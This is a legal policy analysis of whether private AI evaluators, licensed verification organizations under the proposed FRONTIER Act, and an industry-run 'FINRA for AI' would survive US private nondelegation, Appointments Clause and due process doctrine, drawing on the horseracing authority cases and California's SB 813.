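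The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority's rules and penalties. It publishes proposed rules for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them. No rule takes effect without its approval. After the Authority imposes a penalty, a judge within the FTC can rehear the case from scratch, and the commissioners can then do the same and take new evidence. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. The Act does not expressly require the FTC's approval for an investigation, a search or a lawsuit.

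Originally, the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the Act. When commenters objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this put the private body above the agency. Congress responded quickly by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Congress took the wording from the law under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises private regulators such as FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all accepted the amended rulemaking scheme.

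Courts have not agreed about enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling, with only Justice Jackson dissenting, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. On 30 June 2025 it set the ruling aside and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*.

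The Fifth Circuit reached the same result on 11 June 2026. Judge Duncan (2026) wrote in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that investigating, searching, fining and suing are executive powers, and that a private body decided when to use them. He argued that if a city let car enthusiasts with radar guns pull drivers over and ticket them, anyone would say the enthusiasts enforced the speed limit, even if the police and the mayor could review their actions.

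Duncan thought the FTC's review came too late because the Authority had already acted by then. He cited the case of a woman accused of a doping violation. According to her filing, investigators questioned her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. She later settled, which ended the official review. The Act gave the FTC no role in the Authority's suits for injunctions, even afterwards.

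The Authority argued that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to require advance approval of lawsuits. Duncan answered that an agency cannot use a rule to rearrange duties that Congress has assigned by statute. He also rejected the comparison with FINRA, because the SEC can enforce the securities rules itself, withdraw FINRA's recognition and remove its directors for cause, while the FTC has no such powers over the Authority. He did not say whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional. He thought *Consumers' Research* did not help the Authority either, because the telecom company's figures had no effect until the FCC acted.

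The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, had upheld the same powers on 17 December 2025. It reasoned that the Authority "may not impose a sanction without oversight", because the FTC and its judge could review every penalty. The FTC could also make rules that limited the Authority's investigations or required FTC permission for enforcement actions. The court described the 2022 amendment as the result of "a productive dialogue", according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time*.

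The two courts also disagreed about how to apply the test for a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its applications rather than in one case. The challengers had to show that the law could not be valid under any circumstances. The Sixth Circuit found that they had not shown this, and left other questions for an actual enforcement case. Duncan thought no such case was needed because the challengers objected to where Congress had placed the power, not to how the Authority used it.

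The federal government agrees with the Sixth Circuit. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, give the example of a jockey who breaks the limit on using a riding crop. The Authority decides the case from a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide again. They argue that the Authority's decision is therefore, in practice, only a recommendation.

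This is a good answer to a challenge to the whole law, as long as the FTC suspends the penalty during its review. Otherwise, a jockey could serve a ban before any official watched the video. The answer is weaker for searches, because a later hearing can't undo a search.

Sauer and colleagues add that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. In December 2025, two days after the Sixth Circuit's decision, the FTC approved a rule that requires the Authority to get the FTC's permission before doing either. If the rule is valid, it removes much of the practical danger that Duncan described. On his reasoning, however, the FTC had no power to impose the rule, because Congress gave the Authority those powers without requiring the FTC's permission.

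In May 2026, Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Court extended the deadline for responses to 28 August (Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). On 10 and 14 August, the Authority and the federal government filed their own petitions against the Fifth Circuit's decision. The government wants the Court to hear those cases and hold Oklahoma's petition until it has decided them. All the petitions were pending on 8 September, and no report of a grant or refusal had appeared by 4 December.

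The Fifth Circuit has suspended its own ruling. The Eighth Circuit upheld the enforcement powers in 2024, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside too, and the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new one by July 2026.

### A scale of powers

The cases broadly suggest that courts require more government control over a private body as its role moves from informing an agency to acting against people.

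| Power | Agency control that courts have required |
|---|---|
| Advising | The agency makes the decision, even if it always follows the advice. |
| Measuring | The agency can check and change the figures before they have legal effect. |
| Proposing rules | The agency can reject or rewrite a rule because it disagrees with the policy. |
| Certifying | The law is unsettled. One appeals court accepted private certification where the agency kept final approval. |
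| Investigating | The Fifth Circuit requires control in advance, set out in the statute. The Sixth Circuit accepted an agency's power to restrict investigations by rule. |
| Sanctioning | The Fifth Circuit found a full rehearing afterwards insufficient. The Sixth Circuit found it sufficient against a facial challenge. |

The scale applies only to power that comes from the government. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's consent, so it exercised no delegated power and did not need an agency to supervise it. The doctrine would apply if a statute let METR demand documents from a developer that refused to cooperate.

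Measuring is low on the scale because the Supreme Court saw the telecom company as "just doing arithmetic". An AI evaluator that chooses which dangerous tasks to test and what score counts as a failure is doing something closer to policy, so the law would be safer if the agency adopted the method and the pass mark as its own.

For proposed rules, the Fifth Circuit did not require the FTC to have every control over the Authority that the FCC has over its telecom company. Texas objected that the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget. Duncan accepted the point but thought it mattered less than the FTC's power to make the final decision on the rules. In practice, the FTC does approve the budget under its own oversight rule, and voted 2–0 for the 2026 budget.

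The closest case on certification is *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), which Duncan cites for the general test. Federal rules required actuaries to certify the rates that states paid Medicaid insurers, following standards written by a private professional board. The Fifth Circuit upheld the requirement because the federal health department had reviewed the standards and kept final authority over the states' contracts with insurers.

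That ruling would help an evaluator whose certificate was one part of an agency's decision. It would help much less if the certificate alone decided whether a company could sell its product. A court following Duncan would probably want the agency to review a refusal before it took effect, while a court following the Sixth Circuit might accept a prompt appeal afterward.

Private regulators were imposing sanctions long before the horseracing cases. The Sixth Circuit relied on decisions going back to 1952 that upheld the role of private regulators in the securities industry. Duncan read these decisions more narrowly, pointing out that none had considered a nondelegation challenge to executive power. If the Supreme Court takes the horseracing cases, its ruling could therefore also affect FINRA.

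A private body's power can still raise a due process question, however much control an agency has over the body. The horsemen also argued that the Authority's leaders were regulating their competitors. They lost because the Act has rules against conflicts of interest and because their only evidence was the committee members' biographies, which did not show that any member stood to gain. If one AI developer's executives ran a body with power over rival developers, the case would be much closer to *Carter Coal*.

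### When the Appointments Clause applies

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution governs who may choose "Officers of the United States", who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, but Congress may allow lower-ranking officers to be appointed by the President alone, a court or the head of a department. The clause is meant to make the people who carry out the law answerable to elected officials.

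The Authority chooses its own directors. A Texas racing company argued that the directors' power made them officers of the United States, so their appointment was invalid. Duncan held that the Appointments Clause did not apply to them because the Authority was private under *Lebron*, the Amtrak case. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act passed, and the government had no role in choosing its board. He added that no case since *Lebron* had applied the test for officers to people in a private body.

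The libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* criticises this approach, arguing that courts should ask whether someone holds government power, not whether the organisation is private. Otherwise, Congress could avoid the clause by giving public power to a corporation. A 2007 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a similar view. Duncan replied that the private nondelegation doctrine already closes this loophole, because a private body cannot hold such power without supervision.

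Under Duncan's approach, the Appointments Clause would apply to the leaders of an AI evaluator only if the evaluator counted as part of the government under *Lebron*. An evaluator that did count could still comply, since the Supreme Court accepted in *Free Enterprise Fund* that the SEC could appoint the members of the board that oversees company auditors.

Under Cato's approach, directors of a private body would also be officers if they held continuing posts with power to make binding decisions. On either view, the clause would not cover an evaluator with a short contract to advise an agency.

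### Volokh's case against the doctrine

Cato wrote its brief with Alexander Volokh, the law professor who wants courts to look for specific defects in a delegation. He argues that federal law has no separate rule against private delegation and does not need one, because other rules already cover those defects.

One of these rules limits how much power Congress may delegate. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices, and Volokh would apply the same test to a private recipient. The Appointments Clause can deal with unsuitable recipients, and due process can deal with biased decisions. On this view, *Carter Coal* was a due process case, and the producers' private status mattered mainly because they had money at stake.

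Amtrak's later history supports him. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak was governmental. In 2016, the federal appeals court in Washington still struck down Amtrak's role in writing performance standards, because Amtrak had a financial interest in regulating its competitors, the freight railways.

*Consumers' Research* is harder to fit into his account. The Court applied the "intelligible principle" test to the FCC's powers, then asked separately whether the private company was subordinate to the FCC. It held that the two doctrines "do not operate on the same axis". A federal agency does not have to be subordinate to another agency, so the second test treats private recipients differently from agencies. Only Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine was a viable independent rule.

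Volokh can fairly answer that the Court upheld the scheme, so the result would have been the same without a private nondelegation doctrine. But the Fifth Circuit has since relied on that doctrine alone to strike down the horseracing authority's enforcement powers, after rejecting the due process and Appointments Clause claims. His thesis is therefore difficult to defend as a description of how courts now decide cases, though it remains a serious argument about how they should.

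The choice between these theories affects how Congress could repair a defective law. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress could give an agency more control over the private body's decisions. If the Appointments Clause applied, government officials would have to appoint the body's leaders. That could help make the body governmental, and therefore subject to constitutional duties.

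## Would licensed verifiers or an industry-run AI regulator be lawful in the US?

Two plans for private oversight of AI reached Washington in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the biggest AI developers. The other would create an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Neither plan is law, and no court has considered either. Most of what the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO do looks lawful, because government officials would make the binding decisions. The legal case for a FINRA for AI would be much weaker if it could keep a model off the market by itself.

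### What an IVO would do under the FRONTIER Act

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO. Every large developer would also need a yearly third-party audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework, but the auditor would not need a licence.

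A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff, and the Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. The developer would choose among the licensed IVOs.

An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must be of a kind the bill lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

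At least every six months, the IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do about them. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough, and the developer would have to pass it on to the Under Secretary. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report that within seven days.

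A developer that refused access, ignored these deadlines or misled the Under Secretary could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill has no express penalty for a developer that answers honestly but declines to make the recommended change. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover this case, but that phrase may refer only to corrections by IVOs.

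If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the most serious finding, it would have to refer this to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and, in an emergency, begin without notice. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

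Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could do this by letting the Under Secretary order a correction that an IVO had recommended. If the recommendation instead bound the developer automatically, the IVO would in effect be regulating the developer, and the private nondelegation doctrine would become a serious obstacle.

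### Conflicts, records and liability

The bill leaves most of the detail on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Each applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if a change compromises the IVO's independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it adequately.

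For the separate yearly audit, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result. It has no equivalent express rule for IVOs, and it does not stop a developer from paying the IVO it has chosen.

The bill does not specify whether an IVO is a public or private body. IVO reports and supporting material that reach the Under Secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that gives the public access to agency records. Still, the developer would have to publish each report, with redactions for purposes such as protecting trade secrets or national security, and the Under Secretary could review any redaction that officials considered too broad.

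A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

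### Which of those powers could a court strike down?

In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted private recommendations that have no effect until an agency adopts them. An IVO's reports, opinions and referrals also have no effect until the government acts on them. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on little more than an IVO's referral, but it would still be the Secretary's order. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to make a finding and apply any relevant testing methods the department had published. A developer would have to wait 45 days for a court to review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims. An objection to that wait would concern how the government uses its own power, not delegation to a private body.

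The standard an IVO applies raises a harder question, because deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh some chance of mass death requires a value judgement. Two competent laboratories with identical test results could disagree. Unlike the telecom company in *Consumers' Research*, an IVO would arguably be making policy. However, its conclusion would not bind the developer, and the Under Secretary would have approved its methods in advance. The developer's case would be much stronger if prosecutors began to treat an unfavourable opinion as a violation in itself.

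The power to demand information is the most vulnerable part of the scheme. A very large developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to the records, staff and systems the IVO reasonably needs, subject to reasonable security rules. The Fifth Circuit objected to the horseracing authority partly because the authority, a private body, decided for itself when to search and issue subpoenas. An IVO would likewise decide what to demand, but it could not fine anyone or go to court. Only the federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could sue over a refusal. The Under Secretary could limit an IVO's demands by rule, though the Fifth Circuit has doubted that rules can make up for control missing from the statute. A court would probably uphold the access requirement, but a developer would have a respectable argument against it.

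The developer could also invoke the Fourth Amendment, claiming that an inspection compelled by statute is a government search even when a private body carries it out, as in the railway drug-testing case, *Skinner*. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel that refused could be punished before a neutral decision-maker had considered its objection. The FRONTIER Act has no special procedure for challenging an IVO's demand, and penalties could build up daily during the dispute. Congress could largely solve this problem by suspending the penalties until a judge or official rules on the objection.

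An IVO would probably not be a state actor in the rest of its work if several private bodies held licences on equal terms. But the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. If that IVO were still the only one by then, it would look more like the missing children's centre in *Ackerman*. The bill requires a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and what keeps others out of the market.

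### The bill's prospects

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of 9 September. The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand. Its full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*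 (2026).

Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing and auditing. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

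### Two proposals for a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how it would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The industry would fund the body, the federal government would oversee it, and independent technical experts would sit on its board.

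Three days later, Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The regulator's funding, the tests it would require and the SEC's exact role were undecided.

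Neither plan had become law by early December. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, praised Hassabis's proposal. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026). Their paper, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still lists a FINRA for AI among ideas that people have floated. Bessent told a House committee in September that the administration had spent six months developing a framework for AI. He also warned that the large labs might come to control their own regulator ("regulatory capture"), according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

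### What FINRA is in law

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Its members fund it through fees. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels usually has to close.

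FINRA's powers rest on a 1938 statute that lets the SEC register private associations of brokers and supervise them. It writes rules, examines its members' books, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect and can rewrite them. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and then to a federal appeals court.

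Courts have generally held that FINRA is not a state actor. In *Desiderio v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1999), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two other states, treated FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, as private because no statute had created it, it received no public money, and the government appointed none of its board. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), the same court let the NASD demand interviews with brokers who were also under criminal investigation. The brokers had claimed the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, but the court found that the NASD was pursuing its own inquiry, not acting for the prosecutors.

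These rulings don't settle how much power FINRA may have under the private nondelegation doctrine.

### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

Alpine, a broker, tested that limit. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged customers unreasonable fees and misused their money. The panel ordered Alpine to stop the conduct immediately and ordered its expulsion. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold. FINRA then accused Alpine of repeatedly disobeying the order to stop and opened a fast-track proceeding to expel it. This time, the expulsion would take effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine sued, claiming that FINRA was using government power unlawfully.

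In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed. Judge Millett's majority opinion held that Alpine was likely to win its private nondelegation claim on this point, because an expulsion would immediately shut the company out of its business before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The SEC could suspend an expulsion during an appeal but did not have to, and Alpine might no longer exist by the time the SEC ruled.

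The court let the fast-track proceeding continue. Alpine had also argued that FINRA's hearing officers were appointed in violation of the Appointments Clause. The majority did not decide that claim, because Alpine had not shown that the proceeding alone would cause it irreparable harm. Judge Walker would have halted the proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

*Alpine* is a narrow ruling that covers only one sanction and came at an early stage of the case. FINRA's rules already delay fines and temporary suspensions while a member appeals to the SEC, but not expulsions or permanent bars. The simplest lesson for a new regulator is to automatically delay every serious sanction during an appeal. The decision would carry particular weight in a dispute over AI because companies often challenge federal regulation in the courts in Washington, D.C.

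### Applying FINRA's model to AI

FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it depends on nearly a century of federal securities law and on the SEC's supervision, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. No comparable body of federal law covers AI safety. The SEC regulates securities markets, and its existing powers do not let it decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares when Bessent's plan came to light.

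The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan could begin without new law, since developers can agree to let anyone test their models. The compulsory stage would need an act of Congress. The President could not instead have an agency set up the regulator, because the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 forbids agencies from creating corporations to act for them unless Congress has specifically authorised it.

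Congress would also have to choose whether the body was public or private. Eastland and Cook describe Bessent's plan both as an independent regulatory agency and as something similar to FINRA, which is private. The law would require officials to appoint the leaders of a public agency, whereas a private body's decisions would have to be under the firm control of the SEC or another agency.

A private body could write the tests, much as FINRA writes rules for the SEC to approve, if a statute authorized it and a government agency could reject or change the tests on policy grounds. The agency would need the same power over compulsory fees, as in *Consumers' Research*.

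The 30-day review is harder to classify. If Congress required every developer to submit a model 30 days before release, and let the developer proceed after that unless the SEC objected, Congress would have imposed the delay and the private body would only be advising the SEC. If the developer needed the body's approval, the body could keep the model off the market by refusing or even by not responding. *Alpine* suggests that an agency would have to review a refusal before it took effect. Alpine won an emergency injunction by showing that it faced ruin. A developer with other models already on sale might struggle to show that and so might not win an injunction, but it could still win at trial.

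Appeals courts in the horseracing cases disagree about whether Congress can let a private body conduct investigations and impose fines. A statute creating a FINRA-like AI regulator would answer at least some of the Fifth Circuit's objections if it let the overseeing federal agency enforce the rules itself and remove the private body's directors, as the SEC can with FINRA.

A board that included developers' executives would be riskier still, because it would invite a due process challenge based on *Carter Coal*. Competitors who agree on when each may launch a product can also violate antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed brokers to fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates. Developers would need a similar statute, or at least an agreement confined to technical standards. Hassabis's independent board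 would reduce both risks, but challengers could still claim that industry funding made it biased.

| Design | Power | Outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Assess developers and recommend changes | Safe | The recommendations bind nobody. |
| FRONTIER Act | Refer an imminent risk to the Secretary | Safe | The Secretary decides whether to act. |
| FRONTIER Act | Demand records and access to staff | Doubtful, probably lawful | The IVO chooses what to demand, but only government lawyers can enforce it. |
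| FINRA for AI | Test models that developers volunteer | Safe | The developer's consent is enough. |
| FINRA for AI | Write compulsory tests | Safe with a statute | An agency must be able to reject or rewrite them. |
| FINRA for AI | Delay a release for up to 30 days | Doubtful | The law may depend on whether Congress or the body imposes the delay. |
| FINRA for AI | Investigate and fine developers | Doubtful | Appeals courts disagree on whether later review is enough. |
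| FINRA for AI | Block a release before agency review | Probably unlawful | The effect resembles the expulsion in *Alpine*. |
| FINRA for AI | Let developers' executives rule on rivals | Probably unlawful | Due process limits regulation by competitors. |

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, accepts in the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026) that there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial regulatory power. The government has less expertise than the labs, its rulemaking is slow and its decisions can be arbitrary. But he considers the case incomplete because self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge. His caution is fair, because a shortage of government experts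 is a good reason to buy private expertise but not, by itself, a reason to let private experts make the final decision.

### Political insulation after *Trump v. Slaughter*

One argument for private regulation of AI is that officials may use regulatory power for political ends. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, bases his argument on the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Slaughter*. The Court overruled a 1930s precedent and held that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy, despite a statute limiting such dismissals. For decades, Congress had used such limits to give regulators some independence from the White House. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed an independent body to license AI, but Wilf-Townsend thinks *Slaughter* rules out an agency whose commissioners the President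 cannot freely remove.

He points to two episodes in 2026 to show why this matters. In February, after Anthropic refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the government's moves. In June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Secretary ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models entirely. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks.

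Wilf-Townsend argues that private evaluators could provide a buffer, because officials would intervene when they granted or reviewed a licence rather than directing the daily work. The President could not dismiss an evaluator's leaders, and the law could require a formal process before an agency ended its contract. Evaluators could also give the public an expert view of the government's claims about a model. He doesn't think complete independence is possible or desirable, and he accepts that a badly designed private scheme could be worse than a good public agency.

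The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much of a buffer a private body can provide. The more power the body has over developers, the more control an agency must have over it, and after *Slaughter* the President has more control over agencies. The argument is therefore strongest for evaluators that test and publish, and weakest for a private regulator that gives orders. SEC supervision would not change this much, because the statute that created the SEC never expressly protected its commissioners from dismissal, and a court following *Slaughter* would be unlikely to read that protection into it.

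The FRONTIER Act has a more direct safeguard. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would force the government to give reasons and face a hearing. But an official who cited a lesser security concern could argue that the clause did not apply, so it might not have prevented the June order.

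### Capture, legitimacy abroad and secret findings

A regulator that is independent of the White House can still be influenced by the industry that funds it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares developers funding their own evaluators to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies, a practice that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public governors more seats than industry representatives, but the public governors may also have or acquire conflicts of interest. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight.

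Under the Council's proposal, funds from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model, while developers would help pay for shared testing tools. This separation would also make it harder for a developer to claim in court that a rival had bought influence over the standard.

Frazier suggests that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one the US government ran alone. The Council paper predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards. Both could be right, since a foreign government might distrust the US government and Google for different reasons. An IVO with no financial ties to developers would be more likely than a self-regulatory organization to answer both concerns, but an American official could still revoke its licence.

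FINRA's history offers little guidance on secrecy. According to the Council paper, no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. An AI evaluator could discover that a model can break into power grids, and a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a prime target for foreign spies. If it shared too little with the government, officials might learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary. If security agencies took control of its findings, the body could become an extension of those agencies.

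Whether the government could classify an evaluator's report would depend partly on whom the evaluator worked for. Under the executive order that has governed classified information since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. That would normally exclude an evaluator's private report to a developer. But officials might be able to classify a report that a statute required the evaluator to send to the Under Secretary, and the evaluator could then lose the right to publish its own conclusions.

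## What status do US states give to private AI auditors?

While Congress debates licensing, two states have already passed laws on private AI auditors. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California will recognise expert evaluators and keep a register of compliance auditors, but neither of its two new laws requires developers to hire them. In both states the auditors remain private, and their findings are not binding. An early version of California's bill would have let a private body's certificate protect AI companies from lawsuits.

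### How California will designate evaluators

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces the enacted text in *SB 813* (2026).

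Under the Act, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology and other internal services, designates IVOs. An IVO is an "AI auditor" designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. An AI auditor can be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation.

The definition fits some evaluators awkwardly. It describes an AI auditor as someone who conducts "covered" audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, but METR and Apollo Research mostly test what models can do and how they behave. A later clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law, so the legislature probably meant to admit specialist testers. Anthropic understood the bill that way. Its letter of support, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a collection of the bill's versions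 and committee analyses, contrasted audits of internal controls with the technical assessment of models that IVOs would provide.

By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its application requirements and its criteria for designation. The Act sets no date for the first designation. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check their claims. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant:

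- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable measures and methods;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

In setting these standards, the agency must consider existing ones from governments, professional bodies and AI companies. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

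It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of six problems: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list is broad enough to cover an evaluator that leaks a developer's secrets or gives its clients unduly favorable assessments. The Act does not specify what kind of hearing an IVO would get before losing its designation or having it suspended.

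Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and discloses changes to its application and any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to cover the models the IVO has examined.

An IVO may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act gives the agency no express power to overrule a redaction, but the federal FRONTIER Act would let officials review redactions they thought too broad.

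### The limits of designation

Designation under SB 813 is a mark of competence. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo a compliance audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. An IVO that used its designation to advertise a client's model as "approved by California" would misdescribe the law.

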